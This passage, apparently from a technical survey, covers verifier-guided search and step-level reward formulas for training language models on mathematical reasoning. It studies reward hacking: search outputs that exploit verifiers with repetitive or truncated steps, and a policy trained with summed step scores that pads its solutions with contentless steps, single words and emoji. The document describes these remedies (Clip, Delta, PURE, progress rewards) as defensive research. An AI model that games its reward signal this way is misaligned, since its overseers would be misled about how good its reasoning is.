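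### Lookahead search and Monte Carlo tree search

Lookahead search is meant to make each pruning decision more reliable. Before the verifier scores a candidate, the policy continues it for up to k more steps, always choosing the most likely text. The candidate then receives the verifier's score for the end of that continuation. Beam search is the case k = 0. In theory, the later score should be more accurate because the verifier sees more of the solution. Snell and colleagues count the compute as k + 1 times that of a beam search with the same number of candidates.

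Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores the partial solutions in a tree and returns to them repeatedly. Each round starts at the root and moves down the tree, commonly by choosing the child with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log n_parent / n)

Here Q is the child's average score so far, n is the number of visits to it, n_parent is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how strongly the search favors rarely visited branches. The search then adds a new step, scores it with a verifier or by completing the solution, and updates the averages on the path back to the root. Because the search favors rarely visited branches, it can return to a branch whose first score was low.

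Snell and colleagues treat their lookahead search as a special case of MCTS without the random exploration. They argue that exploration mainly helps to learn a value function, which is unnecessary once the verifier is trained, so lookahead search should represent MCTS-style methods at test time. But exploration can also help a search recover from a wrong score. Yu and colleagues describe MCTS as more effective because it can backtrack, but less efficient. A poor result for lookahead search therefore doesn't show how well a full tree search would do.

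### Search against best-of-N in 2024

Snell and colleagues' comparison shaped much of the later work. They used PaLM 2-S*, a version of PaLM 2, on 500 MATH test problems, with the rollout-trained verifier described earlier and a budget of N solutions, up to 256. They ran beam search with either four or √N continuations for each surviving partial solution, and tried lookahead of one and three steps. Every method ended with the same answer-weighted vote.

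At small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worst when all three methods had the same budget.

The effect depended on difficulty. The researchers divided the problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts:

- On the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, unlike best-of-N.
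- On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N.
- On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

Their explanation is that the verifier already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so further optimization mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder problems, the policy rarely writes a correct solution on its own, so the benefit of guidance at each step outweighs the harm from those mistakes.

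Some of the search outputs clearly exploited the verifier. Some ended with repetitive steps that added little information, and others were only one or two steps long. Both are possible when the search ranks partial solutions by their latest score alone. A step that restates a result can score as well as the step that derived it, and a solution that jumps to an answer has no intermediate steps to lower its score. The researchers show examples but don't count how often these outputs occurred.

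They suggest that these exploits explain why lookahead search, the strongest optimizer, did worst. They also mention another explanation, the extra compute that lookahead uses. With three steps of lookahead, a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates at a time. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem.

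### How often search discards a valid path

Yu and colleagues tested whether the same reversal occurs with other models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and ran beam search on GSM8K and MATH with either a step-level verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data or an outcome value model. The outcome value model learns from final answers alone to predict whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer.

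They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the policy writes independent solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The sample size was the number of finished solutions, which is b for beam search.

Beam search had higher coverage than repeated sampling in every case with one finished solution, but lower coverage in every case with 32. The table gives the difference in percentage points (beam search minus repeated sampling) for DeepSeekMath on MATH. In the last two rows, the training problems included none from the difficulty level tested.

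| Problems | Step-level verifier, 1 solution | Step-level verifier, 32 solutions | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
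| Level 4, unseen in training | +8.1 | −46.1 | +14.1 | −25.8 |
| Level 5, unseen in training | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The coverage deficit at 32 solutions generally grew with difficulty, which seems to contradict the 2024 finding that search helps most on harder problems, but the two results use different measures. Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, even if the other 31 agree on a wrong answer. This favors repeated sampling, whose solutions are independent, over beam search, whose surviving solutions often share their early steps. A user who needs one answer benefits from the extra coverage only if the right solution can be identified. Coverage is therefore appropriate when a program can check every attempt, as in formal proof or code with reliable tests.

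The design also favors beam search because it wrote eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, and so produced roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling at the same sample size. Its lead with one solution is therefore partly due to extra computation, and its deficit at 32 solutions would be larger if both methods used the same amount of computation.

To find the cause of the deficit, the researchers examined searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of 4 completions on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. They counted a failed search as a selection failure if, at some step, the policy produced valid candidates but the search kept none of them. Selection failures made up 77.1% to 88.6% of failures, depending on the model and the problems. In the remaining failures, the policy produced no valid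 candidates at some step.

These percentages come only from searches with the outcome value model. The researchers expect the step-level verifier to behave similarly but did not measure it. They also define valid generously, since a path needs only one lucky completion in 16 to qualify. Some of the discarded paths had little chance of success, and a good verifier would also rank them low.

When the researchers raised the number of first-step candidates to as many as 256, valid candidates appeared for more problems, but the verifiers' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The verifiers failed most often where valid candidates were rare.

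Drawing the eight survivors at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score / temperature), worked better than taking the eight highest-scored candidates. At a temperature of 10, random drawing kept at least one valid path more often, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both sets of unseen levels. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate's probability at this temperature is at most 1.11 times the worst's, so the choice is almost uniformly random. Taking the top eight did worse, probably in part because high-scored candidates tend to resemble one another.

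Completing each candidate once and scoring the full solution also helped, by 1.7 to 6.0 points. This is lookahead to the end of the solution, so more accurate scores can improve individual decisions about which candidates to drop, even though lookahead search did badly at equal compute in 2024. The figures for these two remedies don't show how many more problems a complete search would solve.

### How wide a beam should be

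The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, and beam search takes such a maximum at every step. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this to estimate how many candidates a search can usefully compare. They assume that one of n candidates is right and the others are wrong, that the right one's true quality is higher by Δ, and that every score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by roughly

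σ × √(2 log(n − 1))

The right candidate gets no such bonus, because there is only one of it. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

In their searches, each of the k candidates kept gets k continuations, so n = k² and the largest useful beam width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Useful number of candidates | Useful beam width |
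|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because the dependence is exponential, a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider beam.

The formula is deliberately conservative. It counts a failure whenever any wrong candidate outscores the right one, although a beam of width k drops the right one only if at least k others outscore it. It also assumes that a pool of any size contains only one right candidate, whereas larger pools usually contain more. This difference is why the formula doesn't contradict the earlier best-of-N result, that selection keeps improving as N grows if errors are independent and normally distributed. Exceeding n̂ therefore suggests that accuracy may fall but doesn't prove that it will.

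The researchers tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark covering ten subjects. They compared two scorers, the Math-Shepherd verifier and the policy's own perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the policy. Lower perplexity earned a higher score. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Policy | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
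|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifier | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verifier | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Verifier | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

Wider beams helped when the verifier was the scorer, but had no effect or did harm when perplexity was. This supports the claim that the scorer's quality determines how wide a beam should be. It is a weak test of the formula, because the researchers could not observe Δ and σ directly and inferred the useful widths from the accuracies. They also did not reach the point at which the verifier stops helping, because a single run at width 4 on one subject took about a week on one GPU.

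Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing beam widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems, and going no wider if accuracy does not improve. They also suggest checking the gap between the top two scores, which can be done without known answers. With perplexity scoring on high-school biology questions, the gap was below 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections, so many of the choices were close to arbitrary.

### Random backtracking

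A wider beam delays the loss of valid paths, but the search still can't recover a path once it is deleted. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that can backtrack. Its algorithm tries to sample correct solutions in the same proportions as the policy would write them, rather than look for the highest-scored solution. This preserves variety.

The ideal verifier for this purpose scores each partial solution by its value, which is the average final reward when the policy completes it. Beam search can fail even with these exact values. Suppose an output consists of 20 binary digits, which the policy picks uniformly at random. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always 1/512. If the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The value after a first digit of 1 is therefore 1/512, while the value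 after a first digit of 0 is only 1/1,024, the probability that the last ten digits are all 0. By the tenth digit, a beam search with a width of up to 512 has discarded every partial output that starts with 0, so it ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling outputs in proportion to probability times reward gets a reward of 1 a third of the time.

The example relies on partial credit. If every answer is either right or wrong and the search can compare all possible next steps, even a greedy search with exact values reaches a right answer. Real searches compare only a sample of next steps, and their scores contain errors.

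The natural alternative is to sample step by step, choosing each next step with probability proportional to the policy's probability times the verifier's score. If the verifier's scores are exact, this gives the desired distribution, but small errors accumulate. In one example, every string of the letters a and b is a correct output, but the verifier overrates every string ending in a by 10%. The sampler then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, this noticeably distorts the distribution of outputs, with an average of about 524 a's instead of 500, when the standard deviation is about 16.

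In another example, the verifier's scores arrive one step late, so each score ignores the newest step. All candidates for the next step then get the same score, and the sampler does no better than the policy alone. The sampler could still detect a bad step after taking it, but this helps only if it can backtrack.

The researchers' algorithm, VGB, adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. From any partial solution, the walk can add a step or delete the last one. It chooses between these moves with probabilities proportional to the following weights:

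- to add step s: (policy's probability of s) × (score of the solution with s added)
- to delete the last step: score of the current partial solution

The walk also stays where it is half of the time, for technical reasons. When it does move, the chance of going back is the current score divided by the sum of the current score and the average score of the possible next steps. If a partial solution scores 0.8 and its continuations average 0.2, the walk goes back 80% of the time. If they average 0.8, it goes back half of the time. So when the verifier scores a start too high but gives low scores to the poor steps that follow, the walk usually goes back.

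Errors in the scores of partial solutions do not affect the proportions in which finished solutions appear. In the long run, the walk moves between a partial solution and its extension equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the policy's probability of the extension times the extension's score. A finished solution connects only to the partial solution before it, so the share of time the walk spends at a finished solution depends only on that solution's probability and final score. If the final scores are exact, the finished solutions appear in the right proportions.

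Rohatgi and colleagues prove how long this takes. Suppose each intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, and let H be the number of steps in a solution. The walk gets within a distance δ of the desired distribution after a number of moves that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, like

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

The walk ends on a finished solution with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and otherwise has to run again. The total computation grows with the cube of the length, and a modified walk reduces this to the square. With independent sampling, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with length.

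The theorem requires exact final scores, such as those from checking against a known answer, which a new question doesn't have. It also requires every intermediate score to be roughly proportional to the true value. If the verifier gives 0.9 to a partial solution that succeeds once in 1,000 completions, 1 + ε is at least 900 and the bound on the number of moves grows by a factor of more than 10¹¹. Exploits are large errors of this kind, so random backtracking protects against them much less well than against many small errors.

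A weaker theorem does not assume an exact final check and limits the errors only on average over correct solutions. It guarantees that most of the desired outputs keep a reasonable share of their probability, so best-of-N over several walks can find a good one if the final rewards are known at that stage. The researchers also show that, without access to the true final reward, no algorithm can achieve this if the only assumption is that the estimated values have a small mean squared error. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' guarantees for best-of-N depend only on the mean squared error and on how rare good solutions are.

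The experiments used small tasks, and none involved mathematical reasoning. VGB outperformed step-by-step sampling on several measures but usually needed more computation. For example, when a Qwen model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python code, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for step-by-step sampling.

Later work extends the method to other kinds of generation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies it to models that fill in masked tokens in any order, where backtracking means masking a token again. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous outputs and finds that larger verifier errors slow the process without changing the distribution it reaches.

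### Keeping old paths and accepting steps at random

In *Beyond the Frontier*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) make deletions reversible in mathematical reasoning by storing every partial solution. If each round generates N new partial solutions, the store holds at most N × t after t rounds.

A search that stores partial solutions but always expands the highest-scored ones never reaches the older paths it passed over, because the ones it has just expanded stay in the store and still outscore them. It can only expand those again or expand their continuations. One remedy, Subpool Selection, draws a random part of the store and expands the best partial solutions within it, so an overrated path blocks the others only when the draw includes it. When the average score is low, the draw is smaller and the selection therefore more random. Another method samples from the whole store with probabilities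 that depend on the scores. The researchers report higher accuracy than strong verifier-guided methods for the same number of tokens on several mathematics benchmarks.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, avoid ranking partial solutions against each other. The policy proposes one next step at a time, and the method accepts it with probability

(V × Q)^α

Here V is the verifier's estimate that the step is correct, Q is a second model's estimate that the solution will reach the correct answer, and α controls how much the scores matter. After five rejections, the method draws one of the rejected steps, favoring those with higher scores. It builds several solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote on their final answers.

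The second estimate addresses steps that are correct but make no progress, such as restating the problem. Such steps can get a high V, but Q stays low if the policy rarely succeeds from there. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, the method had higher average accuracy than majority voting, weighted voting and beam search. With α = 1, the five-proposal limit applied in about 46% of steps, so the method often only approximates its target distribution.

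The policies in that study had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, and its main verifier had 7 billion. Dalal and colleagues tested policies with 7 to 8 billion. Neither study shows how search performs with a large reasoning model. Such a model would write more accurate solutions without search, so search might need a stronger verifier to improve on them.

### Calibrated scores

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match the policy's actual success rates, so that the policy reaches a correct answer from 70% of the partial solutions that score 0.7. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared scores with success rates measured by rollouts and found that even leading verifiers often overestimate success. The overestimates were larger for weaker policies, and larger on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, than on MATH. A verifier gives a partial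 solution the same score whichever policy will finish it, so the score cannot be correct for policies with different success rates.

Their remedy is to retrain only the verifier's output layer on measured success rates. The new layer predicts several quantiles instead of a single number, such as the values that the true rate should exceed 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. A search can then use the lowest of these as a cautious estimate.

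Calibration does not in itself improve beam search. Beam search uses only the order of the scores, and rescaling them all in the same way leaves the order unchanged. The main use that Park and colleagues propose is deciding how much to search. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed to include a right one with probability C is

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 0.99, this gives 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. If the verifier's score is 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1, the search would stop after 7 attempts, which include a correct one only 52% of the time. For beam search, the same formula sets how many partial solutions to keep or how many continuations to write for each. In their experiments, this reduced computation while maintaining accuracy.

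Calibration matters more for the random methods because they use the size of the scores. Suppose a partial solution scores 0.8 and all its continuations score 0.4. The next move in VGB's walk then has a two-thirds chance of going back. Squaring every score would raise that chance to 80% but leave a beam search unchanged.

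## Padding when step rewards are added up, and formulas that prevent it

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the policy, so an exploit can become the policy's usual way of writing. One such exploit is padding, in which the policy adds harmless or empty steps to collect more reward. If the training formula adds up the step scores, padding can increase the total reward even when the verifier gives every added step a low score.

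### How step scores become updates

Before each update, the policy generates several solutions to each problem, the verifier scores every step, and a program checks each final answer. The algorithm then uses each step's return and advantage to make that step more or less likely.

For a solution with K steps scored r₁, …, r_K, the return of step k is

G_k = α × (r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_K) + outcome reward

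The weight α sets how much the step scores count. Many training runs also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The outcome reward has a fixed maximum, but the sum of step scores does not. If every extra step scores at least c, then n extra steps add at least c × n, and only the maximum output length limits n. Some algorithms discount later rewards, which caps the sum, but the cap can be high. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an endless series of steps that each score 0.12 adds up to 12.

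Suppose the policy writes five useful steps that score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. These scores add up to 4.58, and a right answer earns another 5. The policy then adds 100 one-word filler steps that score 0.12 each, for another 12 in total. The table shows the return at the first step, with α = 1, for four solutions to the same problem. The baseline is their average return, 13.08.

| Solution | Step scores | Outcome reward | Return | Advantage |
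|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, right answer | 4.58 | 5 | 9.58 | −3.50 |
| Five steps, wrong answer | 4.58 | 0 | 4.58 | −8.50 |
| Five steps and filler, right answer | 16.58 | 5 | 21.58 | +8.50 |
| Five steps and filler, wrong answer | 16.58 | 0 | 16.58 | +3.50 |

Training would make the padded wrong solution more likely and the short right one less likely. Forty-two filler steps are enough to outweigh the reward for a right answer.

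### The collapse that Gao and colleagues documented

Gao and colleagues published the first detailed account of this failure in October 2024. Their group was led from Tsinghua University and is not the OpenAI team behind the 2022 scaling laws. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained the verifier from the same starting model, using rollout labels. Step scores had a weight of 1 and a right answer earned 5, as in the example above.

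The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always chose the most likely next token. An epoch is one pass over the training problems.

| Reward | Measured after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 24.90% |
| Outcome reward | 5 epochs | 30.58% |
| Outcome reward and step scores | 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Outcome reward and normalized step scores | 2 epochs | 29.66% |
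| Outcome reward and normalized step scores | 5 epochs | 12.36% |

Adding step scores left the model worse than before training. The 11.16% figure comes from an early epoch, which the researchers chose to report after seeing accuracy fall further in later ones. The collapse happened even though the runs included a penalty for moving away from the original model, and normalizing the step scores only delayed it.

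As training went on, solutions grew longer and contained more steps, while the steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. In one response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the first lines include "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which score between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contain no mathematics. The last lines are an emoji and the words "ready" and "nothing", which score between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42, so the response must have had more than 140 steps, since no step can score above 1.

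This output shows two faults. The verifier gave high scores to headings without content, which a better verifier might correct. The emoji and stray words received low scores but still raised the return, and correcting that requires a different formula or negative scores for worthless steps.

### Why length penalties and normalization are not enough

An obvious remedy for padding is to adjust the rewards for length. A length penalty subtracts an amount c from each step's reward, and length normalization divides the sum of the rewards by the number of steps to give their mean.

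Gao and colleagues tested the length penalty and the normalization by comparing the return of a correct solution with the returns of padded versions. They padded the solution by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence. With the length penalty, nonsense steps and repeated middle steps still raised the return considerably. Repeating the final sentence enough times raised it under both methods.

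The running example shows why a constant penalty is hard to set. With c = 0.1, each filler step still adds 0.02 to the total reward. With c = 0.2, each filler step lowers the total by 0.08, but a copy of a step scored 0.90 raises it by 0.70. Only a penalty of at least 0.98 would stop every possible copy from raising the total, and then almost every useful step would lower it too.

Normalization discourages low-scored filler, since adding the 100 filler steps to the five useful ones lowers the mean from 0.916 to 0.158. But adding 100 copies of the first step raises the mean to 0.977 if the verifier scores each copy at 0.98. This gain is small and has an upper limit, so it cannot outweigh the reward of 5 for a correct answer. Normalization still favors repetition among solutions that are all correct or all incorrect.

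### Clip: no step can earn a positive reward

The first of the researchers' own remedies, Clip, starts from the observation that padding pays only if extra steps have positive rewards. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward of step k = min(r_k − η, 0)

A step that scores above η gets zero reward and a step that scores below η gets a negative reward, so extra steps can never raise the sum. With an illustrative η of 0.5, the five useful steps all get 0, and the return with a right answer is 5. Each filler step subtracts 0.38, so 100 of them lower the return to −33.

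The choice of η involves a trade-off. If η is 0.9, the useful step that scored 0.85 receives a reward of −0.05, and any policy whose ordinary steps score slightly below the threshold can raise its total reward by writing fewer of them. If η is low, Clip doesn't penalize moderately bad steps. At either setting, repeating a step that scores above the threshold adds zero reward, so the policy has no incentive to start repeating it or to stop.

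### Delta: each step keeps only its own score

The other remedy, Delta, replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

- for steps 1 to K − 2: r_k − r_(k+1)
- for step K − 1: r_(K−1)
- for the last step: 0

The last step gets no step reward because the outcome reward already covers it. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from step k onwards, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

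(r_k − r_(k+1)) + (r_(k+1) − r_(k+2)) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r_k

A sum that collapses in this way is called a telescoping sum. With α = 1, the return of every step except the last is therefore

G_k = r_k + outcome reward

Later steps no longer contribute their scores, however many there are. The table applies Delta to the running example with a right answer.

| Step | Score | Reward, no filler | Return, no filler | Reward, with filler | Return, with filler |
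|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 5.98 | 0.03 | 5.98 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 5.90 | 0 | 5.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.90 | 0.05 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.73 | 5.85 |
| 6 to 103 | 0.12 | – | – | 0 | 5.12 |
| 104 | 0.12 | – | – | 0.12 | 5.12 |
| 105 | 0.12 | – | – | 0 | 5.00 |

The return at the first step is 5.98 with or without the filler. A solution's step scores can change that return by at most 1, so a wrong answer can never get a higher return than a right one.

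A small incentive to continue remains. The fifth step has a return of 5.00 when it ends the solution but 5.85 when another step follows, because only the last step's return leaves out its own score. This gain can never exceed one step's score and does not grow with more filler. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive in this example. With η = 0.5, the fifth step's clipped score is 0, so its return is 5.00 in both cases, and most filler steps have a return of 4.62.

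### What the two formulas achieved

Both formulas kept training stable. The table gives results for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with them added to the outcome reward. "Sampled" accuracy comes from drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Reward | Most likely tokens | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
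| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The best result is less than one percentage point above the outcome reward alone, or 43 more correct answers on 5,000 test problems. Gao and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters using the combined formula. When answers were sampled, all six scored higher on MATH than with the outcome reward alone, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When the models always chose the most likely token, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. The formulas therefore prevented a collapse of almost 20 points, but the step scores added little to the outcome reward.

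### Potential-based shaping

Rewards based on differences are much older than language models. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which extra rewards a designer can add to any task without changing the best policy. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and rewards each action by the change in potential. For reasoning, a state is the problem plus the steps so far. Without discounting, the extra reward for step k is

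F_k = Φ(after step k) − Φ(before step k)

This sum also telescopes. If finished solutions have a potential of 0, the extra rewards from step k to the end add up to −Φ(before step k). That amount is fixed before the policy chooses step k, so it is the same for every continuation and doesn't change their ranking.

In the running example, let Φ be the latest step score. After the fifth useful step, Φ is 0.85. If the policy stops there, the remaining extra reward is 0 − 0.85 = −0.85. If it writes 100 filler steps first, the extra rewards are 0.12 − 0.85 = −0.73 for the first filler step, 0 for the next 99, and −0.12 at the end. These also add up to −0.85, so padding gains nothing.

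Delta resembles potential-based shaping but does not have this guarantee. If Φ is the negative of the latest step score, shaping gives step k + 1 the reward r_k − r_(k+1). Delta gives the same amount to step k instead. As a result, the return of step k contains r_k, the score of the step that the policy has just chosen, and training favors steps that the verifier scores highly. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best, even when the verifier is wrong. Delta lets the verifier's scores, including wrong ones, influence what the policy learns, but limits that influence to one score per step.

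### Rewards for progress

Delta still treats a score as a judgment of the step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should instead measure how much the step changes the chance of reaching a right answer. They estimate that chance with rollouts from a separate language model, the prover:

progress = (prover's success rate after the step) − (prover's success rate before it)

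A filler step that doesn't change the prover's chance of success earns no reward, and a step that lowers it earns a negative reward. A trained verifier predicts each step's progress, because running the prover at every step would take too much computation.

The prover has to differ from the policy. Write Q for the policy's own success rate after a step and V for its success rate before the step. Training on outcomes already favors steps in proportion to Q, on average. Adding the policy's own progress, with weight α, gives

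Q + α × (Q − V) = (1 + α) × Q − α × V

V is the same for every step the policy could choose at that point, so it does not affect the comparison. The remaining term is the outcome signal multiplied by a constant.

Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, added to the outcome-based value Q. If the algorithm instead added up progress from the current step onward, the sum would telescope to the final outcome minus the prover's success rate before that step, which again adds nothing new on average. Like Delta, their method gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping in exchange for a signal that can guide the policy.

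A very strong prover is also useless, because it can solve the problem from almost any starting point. Its success rate is equally high after a good step and after a restatement of the question. One way to build a stronger prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose a good step raises the policy's own success rate from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Attempts (K) | Success before | Success after | Progress |
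|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The step stands out more with four attempts than with one, but 32 attempts almost hide it. Four attempts also worked best in the researchers' beam-search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. Under their theory, a good prover's progress scores vary widely across the policy's possible steps and do not conflict strongly with the policy's own scores. Such a prover can be weaker than the policy.

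They also tried rewarding a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate. Every restatement of the question then gets a high score, because the prover can still solve the problem afterwards. The trained policies only rephrased the question and never solved it. The scores accurately reflected the prover's chance of success, but the rephrasings were padding because they contributed nothing to that success.

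Compared with training on outcomes alone, reinforcement learning with progress rewards raised the accuracy of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by more than 7%, and the smaller model reached a given accuracy about six times faster. The best prover for both was the smaller model before reinforcement learning. Both policies surpassed it within a few updates, but the fixed verifier remained useful. These gains are much larger than those from Clip and Delta, but the studies used different models and training data, so the comparison does not show that progress is the better formula.

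A more recent method measures progress without a prover or a verifier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the probability that the policy itself assigns to the known right answer. Let ℓ_k be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after step k, with ℓ₀ as the value before any reasoning. A step earns

max(0, ℓ_k − highest earlier ℓ)

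If ℓ goes from −3 to −1, then to −2 and then to −0.5, the three steps receive rewards of 2, 0 and 0.5. A simpler rule that rewarded every increase would give 1.5 for the last step, and the policy could collect reward repeatedly by losing confidence and regaining it. Under the actual rule, the total cannot exceed the distance from ℓ₀ to the highest value reached, however many steps the policy takes.

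The method, called SWAP, also penalizes correct solutions that are longer than the median correct solution to the same problem, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contributed least. The step rewards count only when the final answer is correct. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

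| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Step reward only | 40.9% | 5,205 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty per step | 42.7% | 2,930 |
| The same, with the penalty spread evenly | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| The same, with SWAP's penalty | 46.5% | 4,367 |

The fixed penalty per step gave the shortest solutions but lost most of the accuracy gain, which is consistent with a constant penalty being hard to set. Dividing the penalty among steps according to their contribution used about a fifth fewer tokens than dividing it evenly, with almost the same accuracy. To check that the measure identifies useful steps, Li and colleagues deleted single steps from correct solutions and had the model continue from there. Deleting a high-scored step lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, a random step by 5.5, and a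 low-scored step by 1.3.

### PURE: the worst step sets the return

The formulas so far keep some form of sum and control what goes into it. PURE, the training method of Cheng and colleagues, replaces the sum with the minimum, so the policy learns to raise its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues point out that finished solutions are often ranked by their lowest step score during selection, whereas training adds the scores up, so the two uses of a verifier have different objectives.

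Let w be the position of the worst step. Steps up to w either lead to the worst step or are the worst step, so they share responsibility for it. Steps after w cannot change the minimum. This gives the return

- G_k = r_w for k ≤ w
- G_k = 0 for k > w

Existing training programs add up rewards, and PURE keeps that code by changing the rewards first. It multiplies each score by a softmax weight, which is larger for lower scores:

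r*_k = r_k × exp(−r_k / T) / (exp(−r₁ / T) + … + exp(−r_K / T))

The weights add up to 1. As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0. In that limit, the new rewards from any step at or before w through the end of the solution add up to r_w, and those from any later step add up to 0, which matches the return above. The return stays within the range of a single score regardless of the solution's length.

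The researchers used T = 0.1. For the five useful steps, the weights are 0.10, 0.13, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.35, and the new rewards add up to 0.90, slightly above the true minimum of 0.85. With 100 filler steps, the total falls to 0.12.

The next table compares the formulas on the running example with a right answer. In the last column, 100 copies of the first step replace the filler, and the verifier is assumed to score each copy at 0.98.

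| Formula | Five steps | With 100 filler steps | With 100 copies of a good step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.58 | 21.58 | 107.58 |
| Mean | 5.92 | 5.16 | 5.98 |
| Clip, η = 0.5 | 5.00 | −33.00 | 5.00 |
| Delta | 5.98 | 5.98 | 5.98 |
| Minimum | 5.85 | 5.12 | 5.85 |
| PURE's softmax, T = 0.1 | 5.90 | 5.12 | 5.97 |

Of these formulas, only the sum rewards adding low-scored filler steps. None of them penalizes repeating a good step, and PURE's approximation slightly rewards it because the copies take weight away from the weaker steps. A lower temperature would reduce this effect, but in a test with Qwen2.5-7B, T = 0.1 gave a higher average accuracy (45.6%) than 0.01 or 1 (both 42.8%).

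### Planning without solving

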